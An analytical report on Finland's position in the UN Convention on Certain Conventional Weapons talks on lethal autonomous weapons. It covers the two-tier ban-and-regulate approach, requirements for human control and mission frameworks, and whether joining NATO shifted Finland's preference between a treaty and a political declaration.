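# Finland's position on lethal autonomous weapons and military AI

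## The Geneva talks and how Finland forms its position

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Finland wants international rules that ban those wholly outside human control and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. It is also developing autonomous military systems of its own. Finland states its position mainly in Geneva, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, have held talks on LAWS since 2014. Finland joined NATO in April 2023, and people often assume that membership changed what it asks for in the talks.

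On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two more years developing rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not settle whether the rules will be legally binding.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) sorts weapons by the role a person plays once the system is running. With a human in the loop, the weapon may find a target, but a person must approve the use of lethal force. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the operator only switches the system on, and nobody can intervene after that. A weapon can be autonomous in this sense without artificial intelligence, by following a pre-set sequence of actions. Creutz's example is Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a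 nuclear attack.

For most of the talks, states could not agree on a definition. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes two disputes that ran through 2025. In the first, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most other states wanted to remove it, arguing that death results from how people use a weapon and is not a property of the weapon, and that the word might create a loophole for systems that only injure people or destroy objects. The second dispute was about target identification. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, since looser wording might include guided missiles. Other states, including New Zealand, Switzerland and the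 United Kingdom, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Both disputes affect how many existing and future weapons any new rules would cover.

In September 2026 the negotiators adopted a common description. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, it covers a weapon combined with technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and that can cause death. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the moment. The depth of the agreement is open to doubt. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

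### What the law already requires of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, autonomous or not. The most relevant rules are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

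All of this requires judgement about a particular situation. A soldier with a rifle makes that judgement on the spot, but a commander who sends out a weapon with no human in or on the loop has to make it beforehand, when the weapon has not yet found its targets and the surroundings may still change. For example, a military lorry that is alone on a road at noon may be next to a school bus an hour later.

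States that develop LAWS argue that these weapons analyse data faster than people, keep working when an enemy jams communications, and may hit targets more accurately. Some governments also hold that the weapons can follow IHL better than humans do. Creutz reports that opponents fear unintended killings and a loss of control, and warn that leaving lethal decisions to software makes it harder to establish who is responsible.

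### From informal meetings to the rolling text

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, opened the international debate in 2013 with a report to the Human Rights Council. He asked states to halt the development, testing and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS) at home until international discussions had begun. Governments preferred an arms-control setting and moved the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Parties to the CCW add protocols to it, each covering one kind of weapon. One of the five so far banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before they came into use. The original idea for LAWS was a sixth protocol or a separate UN treaty.

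Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the CCW parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017 and has handled the subject since. All CCW parties may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend.

By 2018 the GGE had four options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, or no new measures. It has never chosen among them, but it did agree on 11 guiding principles, which the CCW parties endorsed in 2019. The principles confirm that IHL applies to LAWS and that people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

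The work then slowed, and the round that ended in April 2021 produced a chair's summary instead of an agreed report. Later that year the group again could not agree on how to record its discussions. Its 2022 report was short. In 2023 the experts agreed on more concrete recommendations that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, train their operators, and not deploy any system that cannot comply with international law.

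At the end of 2023 the parties gave the GGE the new task of formulating by consensus the elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group would draft the content before anyone decided whether the result would be a treaty.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, introduced a draft of those elements, known as the rolling text, in the second session of 2024 and kept revising it as delegations commented. The text had five parts: a working description of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability. Its central phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", was the chair's attempt to bridge a disagreement over how closely people must supervise a weapon. Most states accepted the phrase but, as Bruun and colleagues explain, disagreed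 about its legal weight. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that IHL already implicitly requires such control, while the United States regarded the phrase only as useful guidance.

The GGE held its last sessions under this mandate on 2–6 March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In den Bosch circulated a revised rolling text on 5 June, a draft final report based on it on 7 July, and further suggested wording on 11 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening of the August session. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

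A few days later he presented it to the committee preparing that autumn's review conference, the five-yearly meeting where CCW parties can decide on new protocols. He called the agreed elements "a monumental result", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone. Human Rights Watch took a similar view of the losses in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but considered what remained a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

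### How one state can block a result

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a proposal, such as one to negotiate a ban. As a result, any deal tends towards a low common denominator, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The UN General Assembly votes by majority and passed resolutions on LAWS every year from 2023 to 2025, but these can only urge the CCW parties to act.

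States can veto procedure as well as substance. When the GGE's final session opened in August 2026, Russia confirmed the rules of procedure on the condition that campaign groups did not politicise the work or accuse states of anything. Its delegate warned that Russia would otherwise regard its confirmation as void. Russia then blocked the agenda on the first day of the review conference in November.

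In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed over the rest of that week. A clear majority initially supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could explain. Overnight it became a protocol again and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both were gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

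Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and parts of his account come from a closed meeting. Stanciuc (2026) also reported his main point, that Russia blocked formal negotiations, in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The American role in the final hours is less clear. Løvold blames both countries in his headline, but every specific objection he reports from that night came from Russia. 日本時事新聞 reported that the United States had already argued for a non-binding instrument in a working paper of 4 November. The final document names no objecting state.

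The outcome is weaker than most parties wanted and slightly stronger than what came before. The GGE, which until 2026 could only assemble elements of an instrument, is now tasked with writing one. It will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028, with a recommendation on whether the text should become a binding protocol. That recommendation will also need consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

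A country's statements may therefore understate what it wants, because a delegation that knows Russia or the United States can block a proposal will often ask for what it thinks they might accept.

### Who speaks for Finland

Finland sends representatives of its foreign ministry, its defence ministry and the Defence Command, the headquarters of its armed forces, to the Geneva talks, according to Foreign Minister Pekka Haavisto's written answer to parliament of 21 June 2021, *Vastaus kirjalliseen kysymykseen autonomisista asejärjestelmistä* (Eduskunta, 2021). The delegation argues for limits on autonomous weapons, and it includes soldiers who might one day have to use such weapons or defend against them.

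Finland's broad aim comes from the government programme, which the coalition parties agree on when they form a cabinet. Haavisto cited the programme then in force as the basis for Finland's part in talks on global regulation. The government sets out its official line on foreign policy and defence in policy reports (*selonteko*) that it submits to parliament.

Much of the detail about Finland's position comes from ministers' answers to written questions. Under parliament's rules of procedure, a member submits a question through the Speaker and the responsible minister replies in writing. The 2021 answer was to Paavo Arhinmäki of the Left Alliance, who had asked how Finland was promoting a ban on fully autonomous weapons, what it wanted from the CCW meeting that December, and whether it was working for a legally binding ban or only supporting restrictions in general terms. A government programme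 can leave such things vague, but a minister could hardly answer the last question without taking a side. On the December meeting, Haavisto replied that Finland's most important goal was to secure a mandate for the GGE to continue.

Finland also works through the European Union. It and Germany helped start an EU discussion on the responsible military use of new technologies, to find areas where the Union could do more to set international standards. In Geneva, Finland often signs texts with other European states. These texts show what Finland was willing to endorse, but a paper with ten co-authors is weaker evidence of its own preferences than an answer signed by its foreign minister alone.

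Early on, Finland contributed mainly expertise and preparatory work to the talks. The foreign ministry commissioned a study of IHL and autonomous weapons from the Erik Castrén Institute of International Law and Human Rights at the University of Helsinki. The study was presented at a ministry event on 15 May 2017, six months before the GGE first met, according to an entry in the pledge database of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent.

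Two years later, according to Haavisto's answer, the GGE held informal meetings at Finland's initiative to prepare its 2019 report, which contained the 11 guiding principles. Haavisto did not say how much of the text came out of those meetings, and as a minister describing his own country's diplomacy, he is not a neutral source. He also said that Finland had brought initiatives and working papers to the talks and had tried to improve understanding of what level of human control is sufficient and how states can ensure it in practice.

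Besides the government reports, these are the main dated documents for Finland's position and the talks around it:

- **21 June 2021:** Haavisto's written answer to parliament, almost two years before Finland joined NATO.
- **2024:** Finland's submission to the United Nations on LAWS.
- **2023, 2 December 2024 and 1 December 2025:** the General Assembly's resolutions on LAWS.
- **21 August 2025:** a working paper on the "human element" by Finland and ten other European states.
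- **September 2025:** a joint statement by 42 CCW parties, Finland among them, on moving to negotiations.
- **4 September 2026:** the GGE's final report under its 2023 mandate.
- **21 November 2026:** the review conference's decision to continue until 2028.

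## What Finland would ban, what it would allow, and how much human control it asks for

Finland set out which autonomous weapons it would ban and which it would allow in a two-page submission to the UN Secretary-General dated 16 May. The General Assembly had asked him to collect governments' views on LAWS. Finland (2024) holds that existing law already prohibits any autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL, and that states should not use, acquire or develop such weapons. It still wants new rules, partly to clarify how IHL applies to technology that changes quickly, and partly to protect states' freedom to develop weapons that do comply. It left open whether those rules should be politically or legally binding.

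### The ban and the rules for everything else

Under the first half of the two-tier approach, Finland would ban autonomous weapons that work "without any form of human involvement" and are also "outside a human responsible chain of command". A chain of command is the line of people who pass on orders and answer for them. One of the 11 guiding principles of 2019 has similar wording. It requires states to ensure accountability, among other things by operating these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control" (quoted in full in Kakko, 2022, *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept*).

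Finland then specifies that it means systems that can set their own objectives, or that can modify or execute their initial programme or mission framework without any human validation. This is the most natural reading of an ungrammatical passage, in which the verbs "modifying and/or executing" have no object.

Every other weapon with autonomous features would be legal but regulated. Finland wants the rules to guarantee "appropriate levels of human involvement" and accountability. It also wants testing and operation to be transparent and foreseeable. States would have to carry out legal reviews to check whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and they would have to reduce risks at each stage, from development and production to purchase and deployment.

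Kakko lists the British "meaningful human involvement" and the Israeli "appropriate human involvement" among the alternatives that states have offered to "meaningful human control", and considers them all essentially the same idea. "Appropriate" could mean almost anything, and choosing "involvement" over "control" makes little difference. The main disagreement is about how much the person has to do. Kakko imagines someone in a box who presses yes or no whenever a machine suggests an action. This person formally controls the decision, but people tend to trust machines and will usually press yes unless they have a reason to doubt the suggestion. As a real example, Kakko gives the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after its Aegis air defence system misidentified the airliner as a fighter.

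### The mission framework

Finland explains in a footnote how much the person has to do. The footnote first defines autonomy as a system's ability to carry out "the given task(s)" independently and under its own direction, including the freedom to plan the tasks and any subtasks. Under this definition, someone else gives an autonomous weapon its goal and the weapon chooses how to reach it. A weapon that chose its own goals would fall under the ban.

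The definition may be several years older than the 2024 submission. Its most likely source is *Categorizing lethal autonomous weapons systems: A technical and legal perspective to understanding LAWS*, an August 2018 working paper by Estonia and Finland included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Finland cites no source for its definition in 2024, so the connection is unconfirmed.

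The rest of the footnote sets out the test of human control. Any use of LAWS must have a "specific and limited mission framework", meaning that people decide beforehand what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. A human must approve any substantial change to these limits. There must also be assurance that the weapon will behave foreseeably. But people do not always need a constant connection to the weapon if compliance with IHL is otherwise ensured.

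Finland's position covers most of what researchers usually mean by meaningful human control. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Eklund sorts the definitions into seven elements: control over the context of use, understanding of the weapon, understanding of the environment, predictability and reliability, human supervision with the ability to intervene, accountability, and ethical considerations. The mission framework is a form of control over context. Finland also asks for foreseeability, accountability and an assessment of the circumstances, while testing and legal review should help users understand the weapon. Finland's position has no separate provision on ethics. It deliberately relaxes the requirement for supervision with the ability to intervene, because operators cannot call off an attack when they cannot communicate with the weapon.

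Seven months later the government included a similar rule in its Defence Report. The Finnish text states that the decision to use lethal force must always remain with a human, but that sufficient human control does not always require a continuous communications link "if responsible conduct has been ensured in other ways" (Valtioneuvosto 2024, p. 46, author's translation). The official English version, *Government Defence Report* (Finnish Ministry of Defence 2024), is a little looser. It translates *ihmisohjaus*, which is closer to "human control" or "human guidance", as "human involvement", and *jatkuva* ("continuous") as "on-line".

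The more important difference is in the condition for doing without a link. The UN submission in May required compliance with IHL, a body of law with written rules, whereas the Defence Report in December required responsible conduct, which the government did not define in that passage. The preceding sentence, on developing unmanned systems, mentions taking international rules into account, so a lawyer could argue that responsible conduct includes obeying IHL, but a reader of the Defence Report alone would have to infer this.

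### A drone that loses its radio link

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends an armed drone to find and destroy armoured vehicles in a square of forest five kilometres across, and gives it forty minutes. Reconnaissance has found no civilians there. After ten minutes, enemy jamming cuts the radio link. The drone continues, recognises a tank and destroys it.

Finland's rules would probably allow this. The commander set the type of target, the area and the time, and the drone behaved as she expected. Losing the link does not matter if she had ensured that the attack would comply with IHL without it. Whether she had depends on how good the reconnaissance was and how much could change in the remaining half hour. If families were fleeing through the forest on tractors, she could hardly rely on a judgement she had made before launch. She would need a drone that stops attacking when it loses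 contact, or a different weapon.

Suppose instead that the drone finds no tanks in the square and, on its own, extends its search into the next valley, which nobody chose or checked for civilians. This change is surely substantial, so a human has to approve it, but nobody can because the link is down. Under Finland's rules, the drone should have stayed in the square until its time ran out, or returned.

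This second flight clearly breaks the rule on mission frameworks, but it is less clear whether Finland would ban the drone itself. The drone does not fit the main description of the banned class, because the commander who launched it belongs to a chain of command. It does fit the explanation in brackets, because it can modify its mission framework without human validation. The "i.e." between the two descriptions implies that they cover the same weapons, but only the one in brackets covers this drone.

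The commander could also avoid the question by authorising both valleys, or the entire province, at the start. Finland says the framework must be specific and limited, but gives no maximum for its area or duration. The protection it offers therefore depends on how narrowly commanders define it, and on whether legal reviewers object when they define it too broadly.

### How much the ban would cover

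Finland joined its two conditions with "and", so the ban applies only to weapons that meet both. It might not cover a system that acted without any human involvement if an army had formally placed it under an officer's command. Replacing "and" with "or" would create a different problem, because the ban could then cover a soldier who flies an ordinary armed drone without orders, which armies' disciplinary rules already address.

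The phrase "without any form of human involvement" is a bigger difficulty, because people design, program and switch on weapons, and each of these is a form of involvement. Read literally, the main description covers almost nothing that an army could build, whatever conjunction follows it.

Other governments have set similarly high thresholds. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared 12 official definitions. In 2016 France defined LAWS as weapons with a total absence of human supervision and "absolutely no link (communication or control) with the military chain of command", and added that they did not yet exist. The United Kingdom reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which Taddeo and Blanchard believed no AI system could do at the time. They object that a ban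 on such hypothetical weapons does not cover the ones states are developing. They also cite the campaign group Article 36, which said Britain's promise not to acquire fully autonomous weapons could sound progressive without constraining Britain at all.

There are still two reasons to want a narrow ban. First, a prohibition can be useful before any weapons fall under it, as with blinding lasers. Second, the military powers might sign it. Finland wants an agreement that includes the countries developing, producing and using these weapons, because it thinks only such an agreement would have a real effect. Kakko notes that no party to the CCW has publicly endorsed weapons entirely outside human control. A ban on them would therefore require the military powers to give up little. For the same reason, it would change little on the battlefield, at least at first.

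The ban covers much more if the explanation in brackets defines its scope. A drone needs no futuristic technology to widen its own search area or add a new kind of vehicle to its target list. On this reading, Finland would ban systems for having features that an arms manufacturer might well want to offer, even if users never switched them on. That fits badly with the submission's last paragraph, in which Finland says that regulation should address applications that are incompatible with IHL, not specific technologies as such.

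The bracketed reading is better, because a government that adds an explanation presumably wants readers to use it. But a treaty would have to state the point explicitly. As the text stands, most of the restrictions come from the rules for the regulated class, and the most concrete of those rules are in the footnote.

### Earlier versions of the same approach

Finland supported a two-tier approach in 2022, in a joint working paper with France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. The seven states proposed to outlaw fully autonomous lethal weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features. The ban in Finland's 2024 submission has the same two conditions joined by "and", so the double condition predates that submission.

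The wording did change in one respect. If a person launches a weapon and then has no control over it, the weapon is arguably "completely outside human control" once it is in the air, but it is not "without any form of human involvement". Judged by its main description alone, Finland's 2024 ban is therefore slightly narrower than the joint one. The reference to modifying the mission framework may make up the difference.

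The seven governments started with different definitions of an autonomous weapon. In the definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard collected, the Netherlands (2017) included weapons that people decide to deploy, that select targets matching criteria people set in advance, and that nobody can stop after launch. The drone in the forest would come close to that description once it had lost its link. It would probably not count under the French definition, since it acts within limits that its commander set. Norway (2017) distinguished fully autonomous weapons from existing, highly automatic ones that operate within tight limits of space and time. Finland later made similar limits a condition for using LAWS lawfully. Given these differences, all seven could still sign a ban on the extreme case.

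Finland's foreign ministry (Ulkoministeriö) described the two tiers differently in its arms control survey of 7 June 2023, *Asevalvonnan ajankohtaiskatsaus*. The survey presents the two-tier approach as the option with the most support in the talks. In this version, states would ban systems that violate IHL and agree on rules for lawful ones. The ministry was summarising the negotiations rather than giving Finland's own definition, but it said Finland supported working out the approach in more detail.

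Finland's 2023 and 2024 versions of the ban would cover different weapons. A drone that cannot tell a tank from a tractor could easily be illegal to use near civilians under IHL, but if a human operator watched every flight, it would not be operating without human involvement. A machine that chose its own war aims and attacked only warships on an otherwise empty sea would fall under the 2024 ban, even if each attack respected distinction and proportionality. The 2023 version mostly repeats what Finland regards as existing law, while the 2024 version adds a prohibition that does not depend on proving an IHL violation but applies to a much rarer kind of weapon.

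Many advocates of a treaty want to ban more than either version covers. *Laws for LAWS* (Minor, 2023) reports that a broad range of countries accept a combination of prohibition and regulation, and describes the prohibited class as weapons that do not allow for sufficient human control. That class includes weapons under some human control but not enough, which a ban on weapons with no human control would leave out. Finland would regulate such weapons. If the mission framework is compulsory, as the footnote says, using one of these weapons without such a framework would still be illegal, but a state could build and own it.

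### The dispute over the missing link

The Defence Report's sentence on communication links drew two objections while parliament was considering the report. One came from Suomen Stop Killer Robots -verkosto, the Finnish network of the international campaign against autonomous weapons. The network welcomed the principle that a human decides on lethal force, but worried that the clause about responsible conduct made it conditional. The network thinks nobody can use an autonomous weapon responsibly, because hackers might turn it against its owner or make it behave unpredictably.

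The network partly misreads the sentence, but it has identified a real problem. The government wrote that the decision must *always* remain with a human, and its exception covers only the communications link. If the link is down and the drone picks one of several vehicles to attack, the human decision about lethal force can only be the commander's earlier decision to launch. The government must therefore mean that a person can decide to use force without knowing the particular target. That view is defensible, and people already use sea mines on roughly that basis, but the Defence Report does not state it explicitly.

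The UN submission offers a reasonable reply to the concern about hacking. Finland asks for testing, risk mitigation and assurance of foreseeable behaviour, and limits on area and time would restrict the damage a compromised weapon could do, provided that the attacker could not change those limits too. A permanent radio link would not solve the problem, because an enemy could jam it or break into it. The safeguards would reduce the risk without removing it, so the network's claim that responsible use is impossible is too strong.

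The Finnish Red Cross made a more careful objection in *Suomen Punaisen Ristin lausunto* (25 March 2025). It quoted the sentence and pointed out that IHL requires the people carrying out an attack to make legal judgements that depend on context. Without a link, they do not know the final context of the strike, which changes quickly on a modern battlefield. The organisation did not demand a constant link in every case. It said that humans must judge legality when they plan, decide on and carry out an attack, and that they must be able to predict what the weapon will do.

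Its strongest example is a weapon aimed directly at individual people. Such a weapon cannot assess whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and international humanitarian law forbids attacks on soldiers who are. A commander can check in advance that a forest contains no civilians, but she cannot predict which enemy soldiers will later surrender.

The best answer from the official texts is that the exception is limited. A link is unnecessary only "if IHL compliance has otherwise been ensured", so a commander who cannot ensure it for attacks on people may not send the weapon without a link. She could often ensure it for a drone hunting tanks in an empty forest or a missile searching for warships at sea. However, this answer relies on the wording of the UN submission, and the Red Cross was commenting on the Defence Report. It complained that the report did not expressly base the government's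 defence policy on the international law of war. Suomen Stop Killer Robots -verkosto likewise found no mention of the Geneva Conventions in the report. Replacing "responsible conduct" with the May wording would have met much of both complaints.

It would not have met all of them, because Finland's submission has no separate rule for weapons that target people. The network wants a treaty that prohibits both systems that target people and systems that humans cannot meaningfully supervise. Users of all other systems would have to understand them and limit where and for how long they operate. These requirements for users are very close to Finland's mission framework. The ban on targeting people is the main addition, and it would remove the cases in which the Red Cross's objection is hardest to answer. Finland could adopt a narrower version of the ban, allowing weapons without a link to attack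 only vehicles, ships and other objects. Under that version, a drone could still attack a tank whose crew was trying to surrender.

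## Treaty or political declaration, and what joining NATO changed

States could ban fully autonomous weapons through a treaty, which binds those that ratify it, or through a politically binding instrument, such as a declaration or code of conduct, which they promise to follow but no court can enforce. Finland's preference has shifted several times since 2019. The dates of those shifts are the best evidence of whether NATO membership influenced them.

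### The ban Finland stopped asking for

The coalition that took office in 2019 promised in its government programme to promote global regulation of autonomous weapons and to aim for a ban on "the development and production of weapon systems based on artificial intelligence" (author's translation). Taken literally, this ban went further than anything Finland later proposed in Geneva. It would have covered a missile that uses AI to recognise ships, even if an officer approved every launch, but not autonomous weapons that use no AI. The drafters probably meant fully autonomous weapons and worded the goal loosely.

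Arhinmäki (2021) quoted this promise back to the government on 31 May 2021 in *Kirjallinen kysymys autonomisista asejärjestelmistä*. He pointed out that Finland was not among the roughly 30 states actively promoting a treaty to ban autonomous weapons, or even among the ten EU members cooperating more closely on one. Seven years of talks had produced no binding agreement, and he wanted states to start negotiating one.

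In his reply of 21 June, published by the Finnish parliament, Foreign Minister Haavisto cited the programme's commitment to global regulation but left out its goal of a ban. He wrote that a treaty unambiguously banning autonomous weapons was not a realistic aim in the current situation, and that only one EU country had declared support for one. His figure does not necessarily conflict with Arhinmäki's, since a government can discuss a treaty with others without having declared support for an outright ban.

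Haavisto said Finland wanted the result that would make the most difference in practice. This required a commitment from all the states where companies and armies were developing the technology. He thought a politically binding document, a code of conduct or something similar offered the best chance of achieving that "at this stage" (author's translation).

This argument is weakened by Russia's position, since according to Creutz it opposes soft law as well as hard law. If every major developer has to join, a declaration fails just as a treaty does. A declaration can realistically add the United States and perhaps some other military powers, and Creutz does expect soft law to make more progress with the great powers. US participation would matter a great deal, but it is less than Haavisto was asking for.

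### A new government gives nearly the same answer

In June 2023, two months after Finland joined NATO, Petteri Orpo's right-wing coalition replaced the centre-left government in which Haavisto had served. That October two opposition members, Atte Harjanne of the Greens and Antti Kaikkonen of the Centre Party, asked whether Finland would support work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. Harjanne (2023), in *Kirjallinen kysymys autonomisten aseiden sääntelystä*, complained that Finland had stated no view on a treaty. It had also taken no position on a resolution, backed by 28 states, that Austria had just submitted to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

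The committee approved the Austrian text in November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and Finland voted in favour. Haavisto's successor, Elina Valtonen, gave these figures in her reply of 17 November, Eduskunta's *Vastaus kirjalliseen kysymykseen autonomisten aseiden sääntelystä* (2023). She largely repeated Haavisto's position on legal form, including his phrase about a politically binding document, a code of conduct or something similar. She said that a ban treaty with broad membership did not look realistic and that rules the main weapons producers rejected would have less effect.

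But she also wrote that the long-term goal must be a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which he had not said. So seven months after Finland joined NATO, a conservative foreign minister endorsed a treaty more clearly than her Green predecessor had before the country joined.

Valtonen also told parliament that Finland had joined the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in October. She presented the declaration as a contribution to international regulation of autonomous weapons. Creutz treats it as a sign that the United States did not want any legally binding instrument. These readings are compatible, because states can support the same declaration either as a first step towards a treaty or as a substitute for one.

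Six months later, in its submission to the UN Secretary-General, Finland said that the instrument could be either politically or legally binding. Valtonen had called a political text the realistic option for the present and a treaty the long-term goal, but Finland included neither judgement in the submission. It wanted an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase taken from the GGE's 2023 mandate, so the change may reflect the official language of the talks more than a decision in Helsinki. Finland also wrote that other initiatives on military AI might be useful but must not contravene the GGE's objectives, a condition that would apply to the American declaration too.

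The government kept both options open in its foreign and security policy report of 20 June 2024. It said it was important to achieve "international regulation, agreements or principles" for the responsible development and use of new technologies, especially AI and autonomous weapons (quoted by Suomen Stop Killer Robots -verkosto; author's translation).

In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its second resolution on autonomous weapons, with 166 votes in favour. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, Israel, India and Iran were among those abstaining. A third passed in 2025, again with overwhelming support. A government can vote for these resolutions without wanting a treaty, because, as Creutz notes, the First Committee's resolutions mainly refer the matter back to the GGE.

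### Ready to negotiate, but what?

Finland took a more definite step in September 2025, when it joined 38 other CCW parties and the observers Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand in a statement that Brazil delivered to the GGE. In Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), the 42 states called the rolling text (the chair's draft of elements for an agreement) a sufficient basis for negotiations and said they were ready to move towards them. They wanted to settle remaining differences before the GGE's mandate ran out and leave anything still open to the negotiations.

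The 42 states asked for negotiations on "an instrument". They praised the text for taking account of existing CCW protocols, which are legally binding, but did not say that the result had to be a protocol, so a state could sign the request and still prefer a political declaration.

Finland was more cautious when it spoke alone a month later. Finland (2025) told the First Committee that disruptive technologies made regulation increasingly urgent and that the CCW was the right forum. It supported the GGE's continued work and promised to seek common ground on a future instrument "within the group's current mandate", but it did not repeat the call to start negotiating. The difference is a reason not to treat Brazil's text as a full account of what Finland wants, although diplomats may have thought making the call once was enough.

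Support for negotiations grew during 2026. According to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, which monitors the talks, 47 countries backed an updated version of the Brazilian statement at the GGE's final session. By then 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, had at some point supported negotiating on the basis of the text. Finland was one of the 70 because it had signed in 2025, but it was not prominent in the debate. At the March session, 26 countries spoke at least five times, including Norway and Sweden but not Finland.

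The European Union could not give Finland a common position to follow because, as Creutz points out, it has no competence in military matters and its members disagree. Some of those disagreements emerged in September 2026, when the CCW parties met to prepare the review conference. According to the UN transcript, France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but it was ready to accept something else if consensus required it. Italy spoke of refining the description of LAWS "in the negotiation of a future instrument". Austria wanted a negotiating mandate and a protocol, and argued that another round of deliberation would settle nothing.

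The Finnish government updated its foreign policy report in 2026 (Valtioneuvosto, 2026). The update does not mention autonomous weapons, and it lists AI as one reason why countries need to cooperate multilaterally. The government said that its 2024 priorities and goals remained valid and would continue to guide policy, so the wording on "regulation, agreements or principles" still applies.

In May 2026 Creutz wrote that Finland "has failed to state its position clearly" on whether it wants a treaty. This is a little harsh, because Valtonen named a treaty as the long-term goal in 2023. But she did so in Finnish, in a written answer to two members of parliament, and the government left the goal out of its UN submission six months later. Finland's submissions to the UN do not show whether it would prefer a treaty or a declaration if both were on offer.

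Finland has had some reason to stay vague. If it insisted on a treaty, it might lose the United States, and if it openly preferred a declaration, it would disappoint Austria and many of the other states it signed with in 2025. Public opinion does not seem to stand in the way of a firmer line. In a 2024 Finnish Red Cross survey cited by Suomen Stop Killer Robots -verkosto, 66 per cent of respondents said it was never acceptable for machines in war to have the power to take lives without human intervention. The review conference of November 2026 did not force Finland to choose between a treaty and a declaration, since it ended without a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

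### Did NATO membership change the position?

The timing makes it hard to attribute Finland's retreat from a ban treaty to joining NATO. Haavisto, a minister in the coalition that had promised to aim for the ban, gave up on a treaty in June 2021. That was eight months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and almost two years before Finland joined the alliance. Finland did not apply until May 2022.

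In its arms control survey of 7 June 2023, the foreign ministry (Ulkoministeriö) wrote that NATO membership "does not change Finland's disarmament and arms control line" (author's translation). It also said that Finland would take the views of allies and partners into account. The ministry would probably have said the line was unchanged in any case, and it was writing only two months after accession, under an outgoing government. The later record is stronger evidence, and it mostly supports the ministry's statement.

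One sentence in Finland's statements on autonomous weapons stayed almost the same in Finnish after the country joined NATO and a new coalition took office. In 2021 Haavisto wrote that the decision to use lethal force must always remain with a human, and that nobody should develop fully autonomous weapons wholly beyond human control. Valtonen repeated this in 2023, adding only that it should remain so in future. The government used the sentence again in its 2024 report, without the words "fully autonomous".

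The ministry's survey also covers nuclear policy, where allied pressure was easier to see. In June 2022 Finland observed the first meeting of parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway did the same, and other NATO members criticised them for weakening the alliance's nuclear deterrent. A year later Finland had not decided whether to observe the next meeting, and the ministry promised that Finnish arms control policy would not weaken or question that deterrent.

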